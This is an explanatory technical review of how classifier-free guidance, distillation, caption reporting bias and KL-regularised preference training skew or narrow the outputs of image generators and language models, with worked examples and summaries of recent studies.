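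Pfrommer and colleagues calculated exactly what one common sampler does in a simple case. The prompted distribution has the two peaks from the start of this section, at −3 and +3, and the unprompted one is a single bell curve centred on 0. They chose a cruder unprompted distribution because real models produce much worse images without a prompt. Guidance pushes the peaks outwards, towards −9 and +9 at w = 3, which exaggerates their distinctive features. It also concentrates the output around the image that the sampler would produce if it started from zeros instead of random noise. In this symmetrical case that point is 0, midway between the peaks, so both peaks keep equal shares of the output.

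Stronger guidance can make a real image model favour one version of an image over another. Pfrommer and colleagues gave FLUX-Klein-9B prompts that produced two versions about equally often without extra guidance, such as an animal facing left or right. They used the same 512 random starts at each guidance strength. As guidance increased, a growing share of the images showed the version that appeared when the researchers removed most of the coarse structure from the starting noise. The other version never disappeared, which is consistent with their proof that the concentration has a limit. Since the two versions were nearly level at the start, the favoured one wasn't simply the more common one.

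*Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that raising the guidance strength of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5 reduced the overall variety of its images, as measured by recall and by the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images. Choosing more varied starting noise increased diversity at every guidance strength tested.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, measured variety by its practical value. They generated up to 256 pictures per prompt and scored the best of k. A model that always succeeds on half the prompts and never on the rest scores 50% however many pictures it makes, while one that succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt scores 30% with one picture and 97% with ten.

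With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a guidance strength of 7 gave the best results for a single picture. As the number of pictures per prompt grew, a strength of 3.5 soon did better than 7, and eventually so did a strength of 1. Strong guidance increased the number of prompts the model handled reliably, but also the number on which it never succeeded. Moderate guidance didn't always have this drawback. On one benchmark, FLUX.1-dev did best at 3.5 for every number of pictures tested. Very strong guidance also causes visual defects that an automatic grader may reject, so these results don't measure variety alone.

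### Distillation into fast generators

A diffusion model may need 50 steps to make an image, so developers distil it by training a "student" model to produce similar images to the original, the "teacher", in one or a few steps. One widely used method, distribution matching distillation (DMD), minimises the reverse KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's.

A student that drops a mode can receive no signal to recover it, as *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) argues. The paper also says that the student incurs no penalty at the missing mode, but the omission does raise the total loss, as in the 60/40 example. A student that covers only the peak at +3 has a reverse KL of 0.69. DMD adjusts each student image by comparing the slope of the logarithm of its probability under the teacher and under the student. Near +3, this student assigns every value twice the probability that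 the teacher does. Doubling a probability everywhere leaves the slope of its logarithm unchanged, so the two slopes match and the student stays where it is. This can happen even if the student is flexible enough to produce both peaks. In practice, DMD adds noise before it compares the slopes, which makes distant peaks overlap and restores some of the signal.

Wang and colleagues compared five fast student models with their multi-step teacher models on four benchmarks. With one picture per prompt, the student did better in all 20 comparisons. With up to 256 pictures per prompt, the teacher caught up in 16 of them. The other four all involved LCM-SDXL, a student trained by consistency distillation, which teaches a model to predict the same endpoint from different stages of the teacher's denoising path.

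The students' pictures were also more alike. Wang and colleagues compared 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the teacher, with 100 from its fast "Turbo" version, the student, for three prompts that both models always got right. They measured how far apart the pictures were using CLIP, a network that places images with similar content close together. The teacher's pictures were on average 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as the student's.

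Several proposed fixes penalise the student for leaving out part of the teacher's output. *DistillAlign* (2026) cites evidence that replacing reverse KL with forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence improves coverage. Kim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *sDMD*, added an optimal-transport term, which measures how far a batch of the student's images would have to move to become a batch from the target distribution. If the student has dropped a group of images, some of its output has to move a long way, which increases the penalty. On three large image and video models, their students needed only two to four steps and produced more varied output than DMD2, an improved version of DMD. Like PacGAN, sDMD evaluates several images together.

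### Training skews and sampling skews

Truncation and guidance act at sampling time, so an operator can recover the distribution the model learned by setting ψ or w to 1. Mode collapse in a GAN and diversity loss in distillation change the network itself, so these settings can't restore images it no longer produces. One can separate the two kinds of skew by varying the sampling settings on a fixed network. Any change in the skew is then due to sampling, and any skew that remains at ψ = 1 or w = 1 comes from training or the training data.

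Distillation can turn a sampling skew into a training skew. If the guided teacher in the earlier example drew 93% men, a student that copied it perfectly would too, and its output would be skewed relative to the teacher's training data. Switching off guidance would no longer be an option, because the student would have learned the skew in training.

Wang and colleagues separated the two influences by training several four-step students from FLUX.1-dev. They compared three training methods at the same guidance strength. DMD2 combines distribution matching with a GAN-style discriminator, ADD uses a discriminator without distribution matching, and MeanFlow learns the teacher's average velocity. The DMD2 student's best-of-64 score rose early in training and then declined, while its pictures became more alike. The ADD student's pictures were less varied than the teacher's throughout. The MeanFlow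 student kept its variety and ended with higher scores than the teacher.

They also varied the guidance strength built into the DMD2 student. The decline occurred even at a strength of 1 and was worse at higher strengths. At a strength of 7, the finished student scored below the teacher once each prompt had eight pictures, and more than 11 points below it with 64. Guidance therefore worsened a decline that the training method had already caused. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reverse KL, because DMD2 also uses a discriminator and ADD lost variety with a discriminator alone.

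Some of the variety that distillation removes may still be recoverable at sampling time. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) corrects only the first sampling step of a distilled model. If that is enough to bring varied images back, the model could still produce them, but its first step was steering different starting noises towards the same few results.

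## How caption wording adds features nobody asked for

### What a short prompt leaves open

Even an image generator that has lost no modes and samples without guidance adds features that the prompt didn't mention. If the user types only "a photo of an engineer", the model has to fill in the person's age, apparent gender, clothes and surroundings.

It learns how to do this from the captions of its training images, which a text encoder turns into lists of numbers for the denoising network. Over many examples the network learns an approximation of P(image | caption), the distribution of images that come with a given caption. The probability of a single feature is then roughly

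P(feature | words) ≈ images that have the feature and whose captions contain the words / all images whose captions contain the words.

The numerator of this fraction is how often the words and the feature appear together in the training data. The formula is only approximate because few captions match a prompt exactly, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. But it explains why adding a word to a prompt can change features the word doesn't name. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) found that a diffusion model associated the word "pink" and reading with femininity. In Seshadri and colleagues' study of Stable Diffusion, "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women.

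### The world, the photographs and the captions

A skewed default can have three causes. The first is that the world is skewed. Most American engineers are men, so a representative set of photographs of them would show mostly men.

Second, people photograph and post some things more than others. A running clock is within four minutes of 10:10 for about 1% of the day, but advertisers have set watches to that time for decades, as Cazzaniga (2026) notes in *It's Always 10:10*. Goree, in *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?*, describes a picture that the image generator Midjourney made from the single word "Armadillo". It shows the animal among mesas like those of southern Utah, where no armadillos live. Goree suggests that artists often put armadillos in deserts and seldom in Central American jungles. Dataset builders can add to this skew. The makers of CC3M, a collection of about three million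 captioned web images, filtered out entities that appeared fewer than 100 times, as Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) point out in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*.

The third cause is that captions mention some features only when they are unusual. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, call this reporting bias, "the tendency of people to not state the obvious". They asked people about the colours of 521 common objects and compared the answers with the colours given in text and predicted by language models. The models' predictions were closer to the text than to people's answers. Training on images as well reduced the problem. But *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) found reporting bias in captions too, by counting the colour words in front of nouns in 2.33 billion English captions from LAION, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion.

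### A worked example of caption omission

Seshadri and colleagues found that LAION captions stated the person's gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of mechanics, 800 of men and 200 of women, with captions that follow these rates.

| Photographs | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Caption states gender | 240 | 136 | 36% |
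| Caption omits gender | 560 | 64 | 10% |

The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" resembles the captions in the last row, so a model that has learned the data perfectly will draw women 10% of the time, half their share of the photographs. The model can still draw female mechanics, and will do so when the prompt is "a photo of a female mechanic".

The omission multiplies the odds of a woman by (1 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.46, whatever the original share. If half the photographs showed women, the model would draw women only 31% of the time. In jobs where most workers in the photographs are women, the omission should instead raise the odds of a woman. Across occupations, Seshadri and colleagues found that the more women the images showed, the less often captions identified them as women (a correlation of −0.46).

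More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because ten times as many photographs captioned the same way would give the same 10%. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that vision-language models, which process images and text together, do poorly on the kinds of reasoning that depend on information captions leave out. Annotators included more of that information when they were given different instructions. *Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets* (2023) instead generated new images and captions that spell out objects' attributes in new combinations.

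### Clocks that stay at 10:10

A skewed default matters less if users can override it by asking for something else. Clocks are a good test because a request for a particular time has a right answer. In October 2026, Cazzaniga asked 52 image models for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. He then asked the 20 current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

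| Information about the time | All three correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hand positions in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawn dial | 75% | 2% |

Some 2026 models still fail to draw the requested time. Two versions of GPT 2.5 drew every requested time correctly from text alone. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 put every clock at 10:10 in all three text-only conditions. In a pilot, Seedream 4 4K printed the requested times in the watches' date windows and left the hands at 10:10.

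How often a model defaults to 10:10 doesn't predict whether it can draw another time. When the prompt gave no time, Seedream 5 Pro set 24 of 27 clocks to 10:10, but it got all nine pictures right when the prompt gave the times in digits. Ideogram 4.5 set only 6 of 27 clocks to 10:10 but got none of the nine pictures with requested times right. Each model made few pictures, but the contrast suggests that training photographs supply a strong default and that, separately, a model may be unable to turn "6:50" into angles for the clock's hands.

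Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) give evidence for the second problem in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*. In four older models, fewer than 1% of clocks had both hands within 6° of the requested time. The researchers built a training set of 10,406 clock images in which 10:10 was rarer than the average time. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the times written as text left its accuracy below 1%. When they instead gave the model the angles of the hands as specially encoded tokens, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which automatic clock reader they used to measure it. Correcting the skew toward 10:10 in the training images was therefore not enough to make the model draw a written time correctly.

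### Wine glasses and cranes

Image models also had a reputation for failing to draw a full wine glass. OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks* includes a request for a glass filled to the brim, and attributes the difficulty to training data in which almost every wine photograph shows a glass about a third full. The failure has become less common. Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new image-generation tool is impressive* reported that OpenAI's 2025 image update could finally fill the glass. The post *Follow Up* describes a user who asked Google's Nano Banana 2 for a "full glass of wine" and still got some space at the top, but this is weak evidence of failure because most restaurants would call that glass full.

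Better models don't necessarily overcome these defaults. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested current generators on ordinary scenes and on scenes that contradict everyday experience. Models that did well on the ordinary scenes, such as Qwen-Image, didn't always have as large an advantage on the others. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn its training patterns so thoroughly that it has trouble generating scenes that break them.

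The word "crane" causes a different problem. It appears with both birds and machines, so a faithful sampler would draw a bird in some pictures and a machine in others. Goree shows a Midjourney picture with both, a combination that is presumably rare in photographs. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) reports the same result from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 without "crane" in the prompt. A prompt for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced a bird and a construction crane, while "a bird and a construction site" did not.

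*Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) proposed that the encoding of an ambiguous word is a sum of the encodings of its meanings. Adding together the encodings of two separate prompts often made the model draw both things in one picture. Editing a word's encoding towards one meaning made that meaning appear more often, even if the model had rarely drawn it before. On this account, the two meanings come from co-occurrence, and the way the model represents text puts them in the same picture. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) was still working on the problem, with an automatic test for words such as "basket". It is unclear how often the newest models draw both meanings.

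### Does Stable Diffusion amplify its training data?

Because LAION is public, Seshadri and colleagues could check how much of Stable Diffusion's gender skew comes from caption wording. They took 62 occupations and wrote four prompts for each, asking for the person's face, a portrait, the person smiling and the person at work. For each prompt they generated 500 images. They compared these with 500 randomly chosen training images per occupation whose captions named it. An automatic classifier, CLIP, judged the gender of each person, and the researchers dropped images where it was less than 90% sure. They defined amplification as

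|% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|.

For engineers, this gives the 15-point gap described earlier (40 − 25). The averages below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Version 1.5 gave similar results.

| Training images used for comparison | All four prompts | "Face" prompt | "Portrait" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
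| Captions that omit gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

Comparing prompts with similarly worded captions matters because those captions are also closer in meaning. Captions with the word "president" often refer to the head of a company or association, while the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" produces a head of state, often an American one. With both restrictions, about a third of the apparent amplification remained. The remaining amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for the other two.

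Using the training captions themselves as prompts removed the mismatch altogether, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. Many of those captions state the gender, which makes the task easy, but amplification was only 2.05 points even for the captions that don't. Both figures were statistically different from zero, and guidance could account for part of the remaining amplification.

This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion mostly reproduces the associations in its captions. However, Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations in which the majority gender changed between training and generation. They would have left out a job with 55% women in the training images and 30% in the output, although the model had clearly shifted it towards men. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder to read prompts, and any skew CLIP contributes is hard to trace because its training data are not public.

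Some studies do report amplification. Seshadri and colleagues cite one by Friedrich and colleagues (2023), which also compared Stable Diffusion with LAION but selected training images by their resemblance to the prompt rather than by their captions. That method doesn't control for what captions omit, so the two results needn't conflict. A person who types "engineer" gets a smaller share of women than appears in the training photographs of engineers. The disagreement is over whether to call this amplification when the model has learned the captions correctly.

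Comparing a model's output with the workforce can't show how the model changed the proportions in its training data, but it does show that caption omission can't explain all of the skew. If captions leave out whatever is usual, the output should exaggerate majorities, with more men in male-dominated jobs and more women in female-dominated ones. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that Flux models fit this prediction, exaggerating female majorities more often than they reduced them, but Stable Diffusion models reduced them more often. In the four Stable Diffusion versions that Gupta and Brown tested, women fell short of their workforce share by 20 to 31 percentage points on average, and by 26 to 46 points in jobs associated with women. A general shift towards men needs another explanation, such as a shortage of women in the photographs.

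To test the effect of training on generated images, Chen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate new images from the captions in the CC3M and COCO datasets, then replaced between 20% and 100% of the original photographs with them. Models trained on the altered datasets became more biased by some measures and less biased by others. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated images' biases may have matched those already in the datasets, or that blurry faces hid people's demographic features. The first explanation fits Seshadri and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion adds little gender skew when its prompts are real captions. Users' shorter prompts might have a different effect.

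### Adjectives that change a face

An adjective can also add features. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces, half with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and half with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their prompts had the form "Front photo of a [attribute] [race] [gender]". The attribute was attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable, happy or the opposite of one of these, and one set of prompts left it out. With three races and two genders, this made 66 prompts, and each model generated 200 faces per prompt.

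Doh and colleagues cropped the images to the face and converted them into lists of numbers with two networks, CLIP and the face-recognition model ArcFace. They measured whether the faces for each attribute were closer to the model's "attractive" faces or to its "unattractive" ones. In nearly every combination of race and gender, faces for good traits were closer to the attractive ones and faces for bad traits were closer to the unattractive ones. The differences were consistent but often small. In a second test, the average correlation between attractive faces and faces for good traits was never more than 0.1 higher than that between attractive faces and faces for bad traits.

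Good traits generally made people look younger, especially women. In the older model, "unhappy" mostly changed the expression, adding exaggerated frowns and downturned mouths. In the newer one, unhappy women also looked older and less groomed and wore no makeup. Even when no attribute was specified, the newer model's women were closer to its attractive faces than to its unattractive ones.

The changes also affected how other software classified the faces. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, recognised 68.7% of the older model's "happy" women as women but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. It recognised at least 98.5% of the men as men, whatever the attribute. This result partly reflects a weakness of DeepFace, since another classifier, FairFace, recognised 91.3% of the unhappy women as women.

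Co-occurrence is a plausible cause. If web captions use "happy" mainly for pictures of young, well-groomed people, a model will learn those features along with the smile. But Doh and colleagues didn't examine the training captions. They also didn't have people rate the faces, so "attractive" here means whatever the model draws for that word. All five negative attributes begin with "un-", so the text encoder may represent them alike. That would make the faces similar even if the training photographs didn't link bad character with bad looks.

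## Why preference training narrows a language model's answers

A base model learns its defaults from text, much as an image generator learns them from captioned pictures. Preference training then changes how often the model gives each answer, and we can calculate from the training objective what those frequencies would be if training worked perfectly.

### The distribution that training aims for

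For a given prompt, let start(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, tuned(y) its probability after training, and R(y) its reward. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model:

Σ tuned(y) × R(y) − β × Σ tuned(y) × log[tuned(y) / start(y)].

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise this quantity. The gain from adding probability must therefore be the same for every answer. Differentiating with respect to tuned(y) turns this condition into

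R(y) − β × (log[tuned(y) / start(y)] + 1) = constant,

and solving for tuned(y) gives

tuned(y) = start(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same derivation formally. The ideal tuned model thus keeps the starting model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

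Suppose the starting model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and A's reward is higher by 0.1.

| β | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 99.997% | 0.003% |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the tuned model to this ideal distribution. At β = 0.01, even a model that matched this distribution exactly would almost never answer B.

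### Small reward gaps and exact ties

When one compares two answers, Z cancels:

tuned(1) / tuned(2) = start(1) / start(2) × e^((R(1) − R(2))/β).

GX-Chen and colleagues base much of their analysis on this ratio. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer become e^100, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1. Yet a gap of 0.1 is so small that, in the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer is preferred in only 52.5% of comparisons.

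When the starting probabilities differ too, β determines whether the higher reward or the higher starting probability counts for more. In one of their simulations, the first answer had a reward of 0.75 and the second a reward of 1, but the starting model produced the first about 6.7 times as often. The formula gives the two answers equal probability at β ≈ 0.13. As predicted, the tuned model was more likely to give the first answer at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

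If two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 and their starting odds don't change. An answer that was 15 times as likely as another remains 15 times as likely, whatever the value of β. In tasks such as mathematics, every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1, so lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

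The 2025 preprint calls the resulting target distributions "unimodal". The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), says instead that their "mass concentrates on a single high-reward region". The newer wording fits the formula better because the other answers keep some probability. Concentration can come from unequal rewards, which can turn an even mix of answers into a very uneven one, or from an imbalance in the starting model, which equal rewards leave unchanged. If the starting model gave two correct answers 60% and 40% of the time, and both earned the same reward, the ideal tuned model would too.

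Changing the penalty doesn't necessarily help. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty changes the target, but the new target still never favours the rarer of two equally rewarded answers. They also point out that an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading out its output, doesn't solve the problem of small reward gaps. Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, consider the type of penalty more important and see it as a neglected way to preserve variety.

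### Possible is not the same as likely

A KL penalty guarantees that no answer the starting model could give drops to a probability of zero. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) prove this from the same formula in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. If start(y) is above zero, then tuned(y) is too, because the exponential factor is never zero. They conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but that follows only if mode collapse means a probability of exactly zero. If the odds between two answers are e^100 to 1, a program that had drawn a billion answers every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have drawn the less likely one. Juneja and colleagues also note that the distribution concentrates on the most rewarding options as the penalty's coefficient approaches zero.

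In an earlier defence of the penalty, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. They argue that this explains how the penalty avoids the collapse caused by maximising reward alone. The comparison is sound, but strong evidence can make a Bayesian conclusion very narrow, and when β is small, even a slight difference in reward counts as strong evidence. The same formula applies to image generators. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows that their target shrinks to a single image as β approaches zero, provided only one image has the highest reward.

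### When every correct answer earns the same reward

A model's answers may become less varied just because it makes fewer mistakes. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes this harmless loss of variety from a loss of variety among correct answers.

Suppose the starting model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 20%, and a wrong answer 50%. A model that always answers A, always answers B, or mixes the two earns a perfect average reward. As Dymetman points out, the reward therefore doesn't distinguish among these models. The KL penalty does, because it is smallest for the mix closest to the starting model, which is 60% A and 40% B. With right-or-wrong rewards, β also doesn't need to be tiny. By Dymetman's formula, a β of 0.23 is enough to raise accuracy from 10% in the starting model to 90% in the ideal tuned model.

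A model that can't represent the ideal mix may end up far from it. In Dymetman's toy example, a model writes three tokens, each a 0, 1 or 2, and the result is correct if the first and last match. The model sees only the previous token, so it has no record of the first when it writes the last. Repeating one token is therefore the safest strategy. At β = 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 made up 97% of the output, and at β = 0.1, 000 alone made up 97%. The starting model's correct answers were much more varied, and about 49% of them were among the six other correct sequences, which the tuned model rarely produced.

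This resembles the earlier case of fitting a single bell curve to two peaks. Large language models are far more flexible than a bell curve, but Dymetman cites proofs that even they can't match the ideal mix for some rules that are easy to check.

Limited flexibility is a poor explanation for another result, however. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both numbers equally if the format was right. They used an ordinary KL penalty with several values of β. In all but one run, the model ended up choosing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. The formula gives the same odds between the two numbers in every run, so runs that settled on different numbers can't all have reached the optimum.

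### Majority amplification

Answers of similar quality rarely receive exactly equal rewards when people supply the ratings. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate what happens when raters disagree. If a share v of them prefers answer 1 to answer 2, a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits their choices perfectly will learn a reward gap of log[v / (1 − v)]. Substituting this gap into the ratio gives

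tuned(1) / tuned(2) = start(1) / start(2) × [v / (1 − v)]^(1/β).

A 60/40 split makes the ratio in brackets 1.5. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. If the two answers were equally likely before tuning, the tuned model gives the majority's choice about 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues say that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows the probability of the majority's choice, again assuming the two answers were equally likely before tuning.

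| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

Slocum and colleagues apply this to synonyms, arguing that the tuned model will choose one of two words nearly every time even if people have no strong preference between them. The top row shows that this doesn't happen in an exact tie, but a split of 52 to 48 is enough if β is small. They also imagine a geometry problem that requires coordinates, when 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use the classical method. A model that has amplified this majority might try the classical method repeatedly and never solve the problem.

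They attribute the narrowing to the KL penalty, even though a larger β weakens the amplification. They reason that a single coefficient controls both how strongly training rewards varied output and how closely it holds the model to its starting point. Setting β to 1 would reproduce the raters' 60/40 split from even starting odds, but it would also prevent the model from learning much. For example, an answer that started at 1% and won 80% of comparisons against the alternative would rise only to about 4%. They propose using a separate coefficient for each effect.

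The calculation assumes that the reward model converts a divided vote into a reward gap exactly according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that training reaches the optimum. It doesn't depend on why the raters disagree. A 60/40 split could come from two groups with firm but opposite tastes, or from raters who all slightly prefer the same answer and often make mistakes. In the second case, amplification is useful because it filters out errors, as a majority vote does. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data for their chat experiments, and much of that disagreement is probably noise.

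### Typicality bias

Majority amplification takes the raters' preferences as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a reason why those preferences might consistently favour the same kind of answer. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters judge text this way, they will prefer a conventional answer to an unusual one of equal quality. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

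R(y) = quality(y) + α × log start(y).

They use the starting model's probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives a tuned probability proportional to

start(y)^γ × e^(quality(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

The second factor is the same for answers of equal quality, so it drops out when comparing them. The tuned model's probabilities for these answers are then the starting probabilities raised to the power γ and rescaled. This works like lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and common answers gain probability at the expense of rare ones. When α equals β, γ is 2.

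| Starting share | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 92% |
| 30% | 24% | 7% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, people tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, with a standard error of 0.07 for both. When an answer's advantage in typicality rose from one standard deviation below the average to one above it, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

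Four other preference datasets gave weaker but similar evidence. Under the five base models tested, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. These comparisons didn't control for correctness. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the datasets, so that result isn't evidence about people's preferences.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters prefer typical answers more often, but it doesn't show that typicality is the reason. The answers in each pair were matched only on correctness. A clearer or more complete answer might be both more probable under the base model and more helpful, and the regression would count raters' preference for it as typicality bias.

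The size of the effect is also uncertain because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Ignoring this difference, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 give γ = 6.7, which would raise the most likely answer's share from 50% to 97%. But for answers of 100 tokens each, the whole-answer log-probability is 100 times the average, so α should be 100 times smaller. γ is then about 1.06, and shares of 50, 30 and 20% become 51, 30 and 19%. Even at β = 0.01, they become only 59, 27 and 14%. The bias could still have a large effect on short answers, or on long ones whose starting probabilities differ by a large factor.

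Typicality bias might also arise independently of raters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model may overrate text written in the style of the base model it was built from.

### Drift during training

The optimum can't explain the runs in which Qwen settled on either 1 or 2. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at how training gets there. In reinforcement learning, the model updates on answers that it has sampled itself, so it reinforces common answers more often than rare ones. Let p₁ and p₂ be the current probabilities of two answers, and let the advantages a₁ and a₂ be the amounts by which their rewards exceed the current average. For a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, Sinha and colleagues prove that

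rate of change of log(p₁ / p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

If both answers are correct, they have the same advantage, but the more common one has the larger p. Its lead therefore grows, which makes its next update even larger.

The earlier model, with 30% A, 20% B and 50% wrong answers, shows the size of this effect. Suppose A and B both earn a reward of 1, there is no KL penalty, and all wrong answers are treated as a single answer. The equation then gives these shares as training proceeds.

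| Wrong answers remaining | A's share of correct answers | B's share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |

In this tied case, the ratio between outcomes grows much more slowly than the exponential rate that Sinha and colleagues claim, and they also say that collapse is inevitable. The advantage of a correct answer equals the share of wrong answers, so the drift weakens as the model improves. Reducing errors to 0.1% takes roughly ten times as much training as reducing them to 1%.

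Practical training methods have a similar limit. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that if all the answers in a group are right, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. Once a model always answers a prompt correctly, training on that prompt no longer favours one correct answer over another.

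Sinha and colleagues tested their account on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, A and B. There were 35 paths to A and 7 to B. A model trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to A nearly every time, despite an entropy bonus. The unequal path counts can't fully explain this, because choosing all 42 paths equally often would lead to A only 83% of the time. When Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by how often its destination occurred in the group of sampled paths, the model kept visiting both.

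They also state that their equation holds with a KL penalty, but it holds only for the reward part of the objective. The penalty pushes in the opposite direction, as they acknowledge elsewhere. If A's lead over B has grown from 1.5 to 1 to 4.8 to 1, as in the third row of the table, the penalty lowers A's effective reward relative to B's by β × log(4.8/1.5). At β = 0.001 this is about 0.001, compared with a gap of 1 between right and wrong answers. With perfect updates and unlimited time, even this small push would restore the 60/40 mix, but a real training run may stop long before that.

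Other work also finds that the path training takes towards the optimum affects the result. Dymetman gave the three-token model access to both earlier tokens so that it could represent the ideal mix, but the model still collapsed when β was small. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a model training on checkable answers drifts towards fewer strategies, and argues that neither a reverse nor a forward KL penalty stops this drift.

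### Where the explanations differ

Majority amplification and typicality bias both describe the optimum, and they overlap. If raters choose an answer because it is typical, their preference is already part of the 60/40 vote, so adding a separate typicality effect would count it twice. Majority amplification predicts that the answer most raters prefer will win, even if the starting model rarely gives it, whereas typicality bias predicts that the starting model's most common answer will win.

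| | Majority amplification | Typicality bias | Drift during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely winner among good answers | The raters' favourite | The starting model's favourite | Whichever answer gets ahead, usually the starting model's favourite |
| Rewards from an automatic checker | No effect | No effect | Narrows the output |
| DPO | Narrows the output | Narrows the output | Doesn't apply directly |

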